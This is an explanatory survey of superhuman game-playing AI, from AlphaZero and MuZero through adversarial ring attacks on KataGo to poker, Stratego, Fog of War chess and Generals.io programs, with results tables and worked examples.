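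DeepMind used a single algorithm, AlphaZero, to train a separate player for each game. The chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each way of moving a piece, while the Go network has 362, one for each intersection on the board and one for passing. The chess network therefore cannot represent a Go move. The training method is general, however, and DeepMind later adapted it to mathematics and programming problems in AlphaTensor and AlphaDev.

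| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It used 5,000 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, to generate the training games, which would have taken a single TPU more than two years. AlphaZero's opponents in chess, shogi and Go were all programs, but the best programs in all three games had already beaten human champions.

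AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's slower method, Monte Carlo tree search, may suit a neural network because it averages over many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A network occasionally misjudges a position badly, and a minimax search such as alpha-beta picks the best score it can find, so a single inflated score can decide the move. This may explain why earlier programs that combined neural networks with alpha-beta search had failed to match the best chess programs, although the paper does not test the idea directly.

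Chess programmers objected to the terms of the Stockfish match. DeepMind had given Stockfish 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had analysed, which critics considered far too little. Each program had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use less time on easy moves and more on hard ones, as it would in a tournament. It also played without its usual library of openings. The hardware was also difficult to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on conventional processors.

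These complaints were reasonable, but Stockfish's lack of an opening library does not explain the result, because AlphaZero also came out ahead in 100-game matches from each of the 12 most popular human openings. In a longer paper in *Science* in 2018, DeepMind reported a new match of 1,000 games, with more memory for Stockfish and a tournament clock. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Its lead was about 100 Elo points in the first match and about 50 in the second, so the original conditions had probably exaggerated its advantage, but it was still the stronger program. The dispute has little bearing on whether AlphaZero was superhuman, because Stockfish would have beaten any person even with the disputed settings.

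### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator to look ahead. For each move the search considered, the simulator used the rules of the game to work out the next position, list the legal replies and check whether the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the simulator with a model that it learned from experience.

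MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns an observation, such as a Go board or a series of video game screens, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates the policy and the value from a hidden state. To consider a sequence of three moves, MuZero applies the second part three times, without constructing the resulting board.

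To train its model, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and runs the model forward through the next five moves actually played. It then adjusts the model so that the predicted rewards, values and policies better match what happened in the game and what the search recommended at the time. The hidden states do not have to resemble the board or contain enough information to reconstruct it, so the model can ignore details that do not help with these predictions, such as the background scenery in a video game.

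MuZero still relied on the game software to enforce the rules, report who had won, and supply the legal moves in the actual position. When it searched ahead from that position, it worked without the rules, so it could examine illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. It had to learn from experience that such continuations were useless.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, despite doing less computation per position. DeepMind also trained it on 57 Atari games, using 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. Its median score was 2,041% of the human testers' score, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. Another version re-ran the search on old games to learn more from them. It reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, about as much play as DQN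 had needed.

The learned model worked much better in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the real rules. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and the policy played well with almost no search. The researchers suspect that the model was less accurate in Atari. Small errors in an approximate model build up as a program looks further ahead, which makes planning harder. MuZero's model also predicted a single next state for each action, so it could not represent dice rolls or other chance events. The method also did not directly address games such as poker, in which players cannot see each other's cards.

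## How people beat superhuman Go programs and learned from them, 2016–2026

AlphaGo beat people who were trying to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, against a program trained only to beat it. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any person once it runs more than about 128 simulations per move. The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, but it plays Go so badly that a novice can beat it.

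### Training a program to beat one opponent

The attacker started with random weights and played against KataGo instead of copies of itself. KataGo's network stayed fixed, and the attacker trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker had no access to KataGo's weights, but its search could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies.

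The researchers first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo, because a program that loses every game has little to learn from. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning more than half its games. Once the attacker could beat the newest version playing without search, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attack they found exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and people then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The rules used for these computer games leave every stone on the board, so a few dead stones can keep a large territory from counting. KataGo without search passed too early and lost 99.9% of its games. After its last move before passing, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move from losing by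 86. This attack is weak evidence about superhuman play because it stopped working when KataGo ran 32 simulations per move. The researchers also blocked it completely by forbidding KataGo to pass while a move could still affect the result.

They then trained a new attacker against the patched program. This took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. The new attacker no longer needed the passing trick, and it also beat the ordinary, unpatched KataGo:

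| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used 600 simulations per move throughout. Searching longer helps KataGo but is not a practical defence, because ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. In each of ten games KataGo lost, a Go expert on the team identified the last point at which it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of these positions. But an attacker trained against deeper search set deeper traps. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million simulations, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

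### The mistake

The attack uses Go's capture rule. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines of the board form a chain, and the empty points next to the chain are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole chain by filling its last liberty.

1. The attacker places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates. The group looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
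3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The ring now lies between enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. KataGo could save it easily, usually by capturing the small group inside.
5. KataGo makes some other move, and the attacker fills the last liberties and removes the entire ring.

In one game that the researchers describe, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began placing its bait at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have rescued the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In these attacks, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before it.

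David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may judge whether a chain is safe by passing information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, this information comes back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties could then look as safe as a chain with six or nine. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing one or two stones to break a ring without affecting the safety of any group or the best next moves. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The experiment shows that the ring shape causes the misjudgement, but not that double counting is the reason.

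### Beating the programs by hand

The attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never played before. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. When the researchers let the public play the attacker online for a month, it ranked with novices.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. By the standard used earlier for short matches, this rules out a true win rate below about 72%. He also won after giving the program nine free moves at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and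 Leela Zero even when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other people later used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Pelrine's games matter more than the attacker's in some respects. The attacker could consult its opponent's network and practise against it a million times, which no human challenger can do. Pelrine beat the server's program under its normal playing conditions, using only a strategy he could remember.

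### Why self-play left the hole

Many professionals and amateurs had studied and practised with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. Closed rings with enemy stones inside and outside are rare in normal play. They are also rare in self-play, because neither copy of the network has learned that building and attacking one can win. The network therefore rarely loses a training game because of this mistake. Tesauro had warned about this kind of blind spot after his success in backgammon.

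In theory, idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game like Go, an opponent could not exploit such a strategy. But real training explores only a tiny part of the game, and it rewards a network for beating the opponents that self-play produces, not every possible opponent. The outcome in Go is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. A single rating for each player cannot represent this cycle, which is another reason a very high Elo rating does not guarantee wins against all opponents. The attacker's win rate also gives a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, a measure of worst-case loss that researchers have used most in poker.

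### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo to resist the attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 of its games against an updated network at 1,600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against updated networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

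In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after more training, along with two other repairs. They trained new attackers against each defended program, which is the right test because a determined opponent would also adapt.

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's ring positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
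| Wu's ring positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's ring positions, network of May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

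In each of the defence's nine rounds, the researchers trained an attacker, then retrained KataGo with 18% of its games against that attacker. The final version beat all the attackers from the earlier rounds, but a new attacker beat it by making minor changes to the ring's size and position that a person would hardly notice. The defence did have some effect. The separately trained attacker, which took less than 5% as much computing power to train as the defended program, won only 4% of its games when that program ran 4,096 simulations. But the training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version beat the defended one in 66% of games at equal search.

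One suspected cause of KataGo's weakness was its convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. By their estimate it reached the level of the top human players at 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 simulations. The researchers conclude that self-play training is a likely cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would help.

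Combining the two designs may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network with both kinds of layer cut an attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. According to Tseng and colleagues, this test used ring positions from the original attack. Every defence in this line of research has done well against existing attacks, so the figure doesn't indicate how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

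### Did KataGo ever understand Go?

The ring attack gives real support to the view that KataGo never understood Go and had only learned what usually works. KataGo makes a mistake that a beginner can see, and training on many examples of rings did not give it a reliable grasp of rings in general, which a person can get from one explanation.

But perhaps any player would look foolish if attacked this way. Nobody can play perfect Go, so every player has weaknesses, and no one has run the same test on a human champion. The test would require a champion to play a million games without learning from any of them, against an opponent that could find out what the champion would do in any position. People who lose to a trick remember it and change their play, whereas KataGo's network stayed the same from one game to the next.

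This explains why KataGo has faults, but not why they are so simple. Tseng and colleagues propose a useful standard, human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill, brought in at the right moment, would consistently do much better. None of the defended programs passes, because an amateur could stop nearly all of the attacks, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. A human champion surely has exploitable habits too, but it is hard to believe that one would keep losing to a trap that any club player could point out.

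Still, KataGo understands something about Go. Otherwise it could not outplay professionals in positions that neither side had seen before, and with enough search it usually finds the move that saves the ring. The evidence suggests that it cannot judge the safety of a ring, which normal opponents almost never require it to do. It is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, but not against people who know the trap. Test reports should therefore state what the opponents knew about the program and whether they had a chance to practise against it.

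### What players learned from the programs

Pelrine learned the trap by studying a program's games, and professionals have improved their ordinary play the same way. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind says that professionals now study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero preferred to the traditional ones, and that AlphaGo Zero's sequences have become the norm in top competitions. Independent measurements are better evidence than his account.

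In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that departed from all earlier games also became more common and were more often good. Because a program judged the moves, some of the improvement may reflect players memorising moves that programs rate highly, but the result is evidence against the fear that people would stop thinking for themselves.

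The first professional to copy a program's opening plays something new, but as many others copy it, their games become more alike. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found both more novelty and convergence on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled down.

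Their own study concerns complexity. It measures how far the fights on a Go board depend on one another, which the researchers call tension. They treat each chain of stones and each contested area as a point in a network, and calculate the strength of the link between points i and j as follows:

w(i,j) = F × |average of Δi × Δj| × √(Ei × Ej) / 19

F shrinks as the distance between the two places grows. To find Δ, KataGo predicts who will end up owning each part of the board, before and after the player to move puts a stone on a random empty point. Δi is the change in the prediction for i, so the link is strong if the same stone tends to affect both places. E depends on the number of liberties a chain has, or on the size of a contested area, and 19 is the width of the board.

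The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many places are strongly connected at once. If two chains share a link of 0.3, the tension is 0.3. Adding a second pair with the same link but no connection to the first leaves the tension at 0.3. If three chains are all linked to one another at 0.3, the tension rises to 0.6, because settling any one of them affects the other two.

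Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. The total was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its pre-2008 level. Better play in general does not explain the rise, because among modern players tension falls steadily from beginners to experts. Beginners create tension by fighting at close quarters, while strong players create it by leaving several distant situations unresolved. On this measure, professionals after 2016 are closer to Leela Zero than their predecessors were.

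These data do not fully support the title's claim. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The researchers connect it with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Programs are more plausibly linked to the later surge. But the study compares periods rather than players who did and did not train with programs, so changes in the players or tournaments sampled could also have contributed. Higher tension also does not mean better play. In evenly balanced positions, human error rates still climb through the late middle of the game, while programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals seem to have accepted more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as programs do.

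In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters strategic concepts taken from AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to such concepts, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that did not already appear in human games. Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers to similar positions, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first. The sample was small, and practice with this kind of puzzle may explain part of the gain, but the experiment tested learning more directly than a comparison of historical games can.

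## Poker, Stratego and other games with hidden information, 2017–2026

AlphaZero and MuZero give each position a value and search for the move that leads to the best position. This works in Go because both players see the same board. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes about the bettor's cards, and that belief depends on how often the bettor bluffs. Hidden-information games such as poker, in which players cannot see everything relevant, therefore needed different methods.

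### Why hidden cards break ordinary tree search

A simplified last round of poker shows the problem. The pot holds 100 chips. Player A has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and only A knows which. A can bet 100 chips or show the cards without betting. If A bets, player B can match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). B's hand beats only A's worthless hand. A always bets with the unbeatable hand and has to decide how often to bluff with the worthless one.

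| How often A bluffs | B's best reply | A's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 50 chips |
| Always | Always call | 50 chips |
| Half the time | Calling and folding do equally well | 75 chips |

A can guarantee no more than 75 chips. If A bluffs half the time and B calls half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much less it earns than equilibrium play when the opponent knows the strategy and plays the best reply. Never bluffing and always bluffing each have an exploitability of 25 chips per hand.

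Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision depends on what the players would have done in other situations, including with cards they don't hold. For example, with the same cards and the same bet, a single bluff by player A would gain 100 chips if player B has learned that A never bluffs, but lose 100 if B has learned that A always bluffs.

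An ordinary search could guess the hidden cards many times, search each deal as if all the cards were face up, and average the results. It would never find bluffing profitable, because an opponent who can see the cards always calls a bluff.

In a two-player game where one side's gains are the other's losses, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. But it may win less from a weak player than a strategy that targets that player's mistakes.

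### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimisation

Programs can approach an equilibrium by tracking regret, which is how much better each alternative would have done than the action they took. Suppose a program plays rock against paper and loses a point. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a point, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. Regret matching chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total positive regret, so next time the program plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

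If it then plays scissors against rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, so it next plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/3. When two programs play each other this way, their current strategies may keep shifting in response to each other, but each program's average strategy approaches the equilibrium of one third for each action.

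Poker has far too many complete strategies for a program to keep a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, instead runs regret matching separately at every decision point. A decision point groups all the situations that look the same to the player who must act. The regret for action a is:

r(a) = Σ w(h) × [v(h, a) − v(h)], summed over the situations h in the group

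Here v(h, a) is the value of taking action a in situation h, and v(h) is the value of the player's current strategy there. The weight w(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to h if the player always chose the actions leading to it.

In the example above, suppose that A always bluffs and B calls half the time. When A bets, both of A's hands have a weight of ½. Calling loses 100 chips to the unbeatable hand and wins 200 from the worthless one, so its weighted value is ½ × (−100) + ½ × 200 = 50. Folding is worth 0 and calling half the time is worth 25, so the regret is +25 for calling and −25 for folding, and B will call more. Bluffing then becomes less profitable, and A's regrets shift towards bluffing less. If A bluffs half the time, the worthless hand's weight drops to ¼. Calling is then worth −50 + 50 = 0, the same as folding, and B has no reason to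 change.

A player's regret over the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the decision points, so reducing the regret at each decision point brings the players' average strategies towards an equilibrium. The proof covers only two-player zero-sum games.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a faster form of CFR to nearly solve two-player limit hold'em, a kind of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. An opponent using the best possible counter-strategy would win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Even after playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, that opponent could not be confident of being ahead. This limit on losses is much stronger evidence of the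 strategy's quality than a match against people, because it covers every possible opponent.

### DeepStack and Libratus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game far too large to solve this way. Earlier programs grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, and solved the smaller game in advance. Opponents could exploit the simplification, for example by betting amounts it left out.

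DeepStack, from researchers in Alberta and Prague, recomputed its strategy at every decision. It tracked how likely it was to hold each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, given its own play so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. It then ran CFR a few moves ahead. Like AlphaGo, it used a neural network to evaluate the positions where its search stopped, but these positions included the probabilities of both players' hands as well as the pot and the shared cards. The network estimated a value for every hand at once. It had learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations that the researchers had solved.

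At the end of 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won 49 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider 5 per 100 a good margin. Eleven of the 33 finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat all eleven, ten of them by a statistically significant margin under the two-tailed 5% test in *DeepStack* (2017). However, few of the 33 specialized in two-player poker, and awarding prizes only to the top three may have encouraged reckless play.

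Libratus played stronger opponents. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built it in three parts:

- Before the match, it used CFR on a simplified game to compute a complete strategy, which the researchers called the blueprint.
- During a hand, it solved the remaining part of the game in more detail, including the exact amounts that its opponent had bet. Its method ensured that the opponent could not do better against the new strategy than against the blueprint, apart from errors in the program's estimates.
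- Overnight, it computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and the blueprint did not cover.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, who split $200,000 based on their results. Both sides adapted during the match, and the professionals met in the evenings to compare notes on Libratus's weaknesses. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Its predecessor, Claudico, had lost about 9 per 100 over 80,000 hands in 2015.

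### Separating skill from luck

One lucky hand can win 200 big blinds, so poker matches need many hands or a way to reduce the luck. The organisers of the Libratus match dealt the same cards at two tables with the seats reversed, so that if a professional had the better cards at one table, Libratus had them at the other. When a player had bet everything before the last card, the organisers scored the hand as the average result over all the cards that could still come. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a win as large as Libratus's about once in 5,000 matches.

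DeepStack's researchers used a method called AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the measured results. After each new card, it compares the estimated value of the hand with the average over all the cards that might have come. If the average is 2 big blinds and the actual card raises DeepStack's expected winnings to 5, AIVAT deducts 3 from DeepStack's result. It also corrects for the program's own random choices, which is possible because the program's strategy is known. The corrections average to zero, so poor estimates make the method less effective but do not favour either side. DeepStack's winnings were about four standard errors above zero before this adjustment and more than 20 after it.

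### Pluribus and games with more than two players

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which played six-player no-limit hold'em. It computed its baseline strategy, called the blueprint, by self-play in eight days on a single 64-core server, at a cost of about $150 at cloud prices. During play, it searched a few moves ahead and assumed that, beyond that point, each opponent could choose among four strategies: the blueprint, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Plans that worked against only one style of opponent therefore scored poorly.

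| Test | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per 100 hands, in big blinds | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus and five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.014 |

Pluribus played 13 professionals in the first test, each of whom had won at least a million dollars at poker, and two in the second. AIVAT had already removed much of the luck from both results. The first result is good evidence that Pluribus was a winning player at that table, but it is far less conclusive than the result for Libratus and would narrowly miss significance under the two-tailed test used for DeepStack.

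Pluribus also lacked the theoretical support that two-player programs have, so the case for calling it superhuman rests entirely on its results. Suppose three people each choose a place on a circle and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any three equally spaced places form an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each person picks a place from a different equilibrium, the three places will probably not be equally spaced. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. With three or more players, a player who follows an equilibrium can also lose money when two opponents' choices happen to help each other, and CFR may not reach an equilibrium at all.

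### DeepNash in Stratego

Researchers also looked for methods that worked in many games. *Student of Games* (2021) combined self-play, search and a form of CFR in one algorithm that played chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. But searches in the style of DeepStack consider every hand a player might hold, which is practical with the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em but impossible in Stratego.

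In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Players take turns moving a piece, and moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle that reveals the ranks of both. The higher rank usually wins, and capturing the flag wins the game. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) gives the number of possible states as 10⁵³⁵, compared with 10¹⁶⁴ in hold'em. Google DeepMind (2022) concluded that tree search could not scale to Stratego, and its program, DeepNash, did not use it.

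Ordinary self-play tends to go round in circles in hidden-information games, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash damped this movement by repeating three steps:

1. Add a penalty to the game for straying too far from a reference policy.
2. Train by self-play until the policy settles in this altered game.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference, and start again.

Each round brings the policy closer to an equilibrium of the real game. After about 5.5 billion games, DeepNash could bluff, sacrifice pieces for information, and leave strong pieces unmoved to hide their rank. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game-changer*, it won 97% of its matches against other programs and 42 of 50 online games against people. This put it in the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego site, which showed that it played at expert level but not that it could beat the best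 players. The Decoder also says that DeepNash should win at least half its games even against a perfect opponent, but that would be true only of an exact equilibrium, and DeepNash's was approximate.

### Ataraxos: a cheaper and stronger Stratego program

In November 2025, Sokota and colleagues announced a much stronger program, Ataraxos, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. A fuller account appeared in *Nature* the following autumn. Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both learned from self-play, starting with no knowledge of strategy.

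Like DeepNash, Ataraxos trained with a penalty, but its penalty discouraged moving too far from near-random play. The main innovation was coordinating the strength of this penalty with the size of each change to the policy. Training began with a strong penalty and large changes, then gradually shifted to a weak penalty and small changes. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

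Training took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus four days on four more for a third network, which estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. The program played 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) puts the cost below $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to repeat DeepNash's training at current prices.

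Ataraxos also searches during play, which DeepNash did not. Before each move, the third network generates plausible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, Ataraxos then plays on from the resulting positions, using its own policy for both sides, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. In the match described below, it used 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, and took about 1.3 seconds per move.

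Go programs usually play the move that the search likes best, but this would make a Stratego player predictable. Ataraxos instead uses the search to adjust its probabilities, with one more step of the kind it took in training:

new probability of a ∝ [p(a) × m(a)^(ηα) × e^(η q(a))]^(1/(1+ηα))

Here p(a) is the policy's current probability for move a, q(a) is the move's value from the search, and m(a) is its probability under the near-random policy. The number η controls the size of the step, and α controls the strength of the pull towards m. Suppose the policy attacks with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4, while the search gives values of 0.1 for attacking and 0.3 for waiting. If η is 5, α is 0.05 and m is 0.5 for both moves, the probability of waiting rises from 0.4 to about 0.62. The program will still attack about 38% of the time, so an opponent can't count on it to wait.

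The search relies on guesses about hidden pieces that come from self-play games, so it treats every opponent as if they played like Ataraxos. An unusual human arrangement could make those guesses wrong. The researchers randomly switched off parts of the third network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar positions.

### The match with Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion from the Netherlands who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks in total. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If both players had been equally likely to win each decisive game, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 would have been about 1 in 3,900. Sokota and colleagues caution that the games were not independent,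 because Niemeijer could adapt his play.

The terms gave Niemeijer an important advantage, because he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. Strong Stratego players take risks and randomise their play, so they rarely beat each other by wide margins. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

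These results are good evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman at Stratego. It could still have a serious weakness, because 20 games give a person far less chance to find one than the million training games that attackers had against KataGo.

Sokota and colleagues trained separate programs for three other games. In Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side, their program won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The other two programs outperformed earlier ones in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game that pits one player against two. The researchers compared their programs with people only in the two forms of Stratego.

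### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player may not know what the opponent can see, or what the opponent knows about the player's own view. Poker programs avoid this difficulty because everyone knows which cards are hidden, so a search can start from a complete list of possible hands. In Fog of War chess, the list of possible positions is far too long for this approach.

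In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented Obscuro, whose search does not need that complete list. They report that it was significantly stronger than the best earlier program and than human players, including the world's best, and call it the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. Obscuro reached this level through better search, whereas DeepNash used no search.

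### Generals.io and two months of public play

MIT EECS's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes recent work in which carefully tuned policy gradient methods did as well as or better than algorithms built on game theory in hidden-information games. Researchers had long assumed that these games needed the game-theoretic algorithms. Policy gradients are a more general family of methods, which AlphaGo used in its self-play training.

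*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tried this approach in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base. Players see only their own territory and the cells next to it, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has. Both players can move every half-second.

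The program trained for seven days on four processors, playing only against the current version of itself. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. At first the bases were two to six cells apart, because a program making random moves would almost never find a distant one. The researchers increased the distance as the program improved. They found that the network usually played better with a running average of its weights from training than with its latest weights, perhaps because the average retained defences against strategies that the current version no longer used.

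The finished program played on the public ranking ladder for two months without further training. It came first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. The site does not publish all the information behind its ratings, so the researchers collected all 173,776 ranked games from the period and recalculated the ratings of all 14,616 players.

The program came first under all six versions of the calculation, but the evidence is weaker when recent games receive more weight. In the Elo version that reflects roughly the last 40 games, it led by 154 points, with a 0.3% chance that another player deserved an equal or higher rating. In the version that reflects only about the last ten, its lead was similar but that chance was 25%, because luck has a larger effect over so few games.

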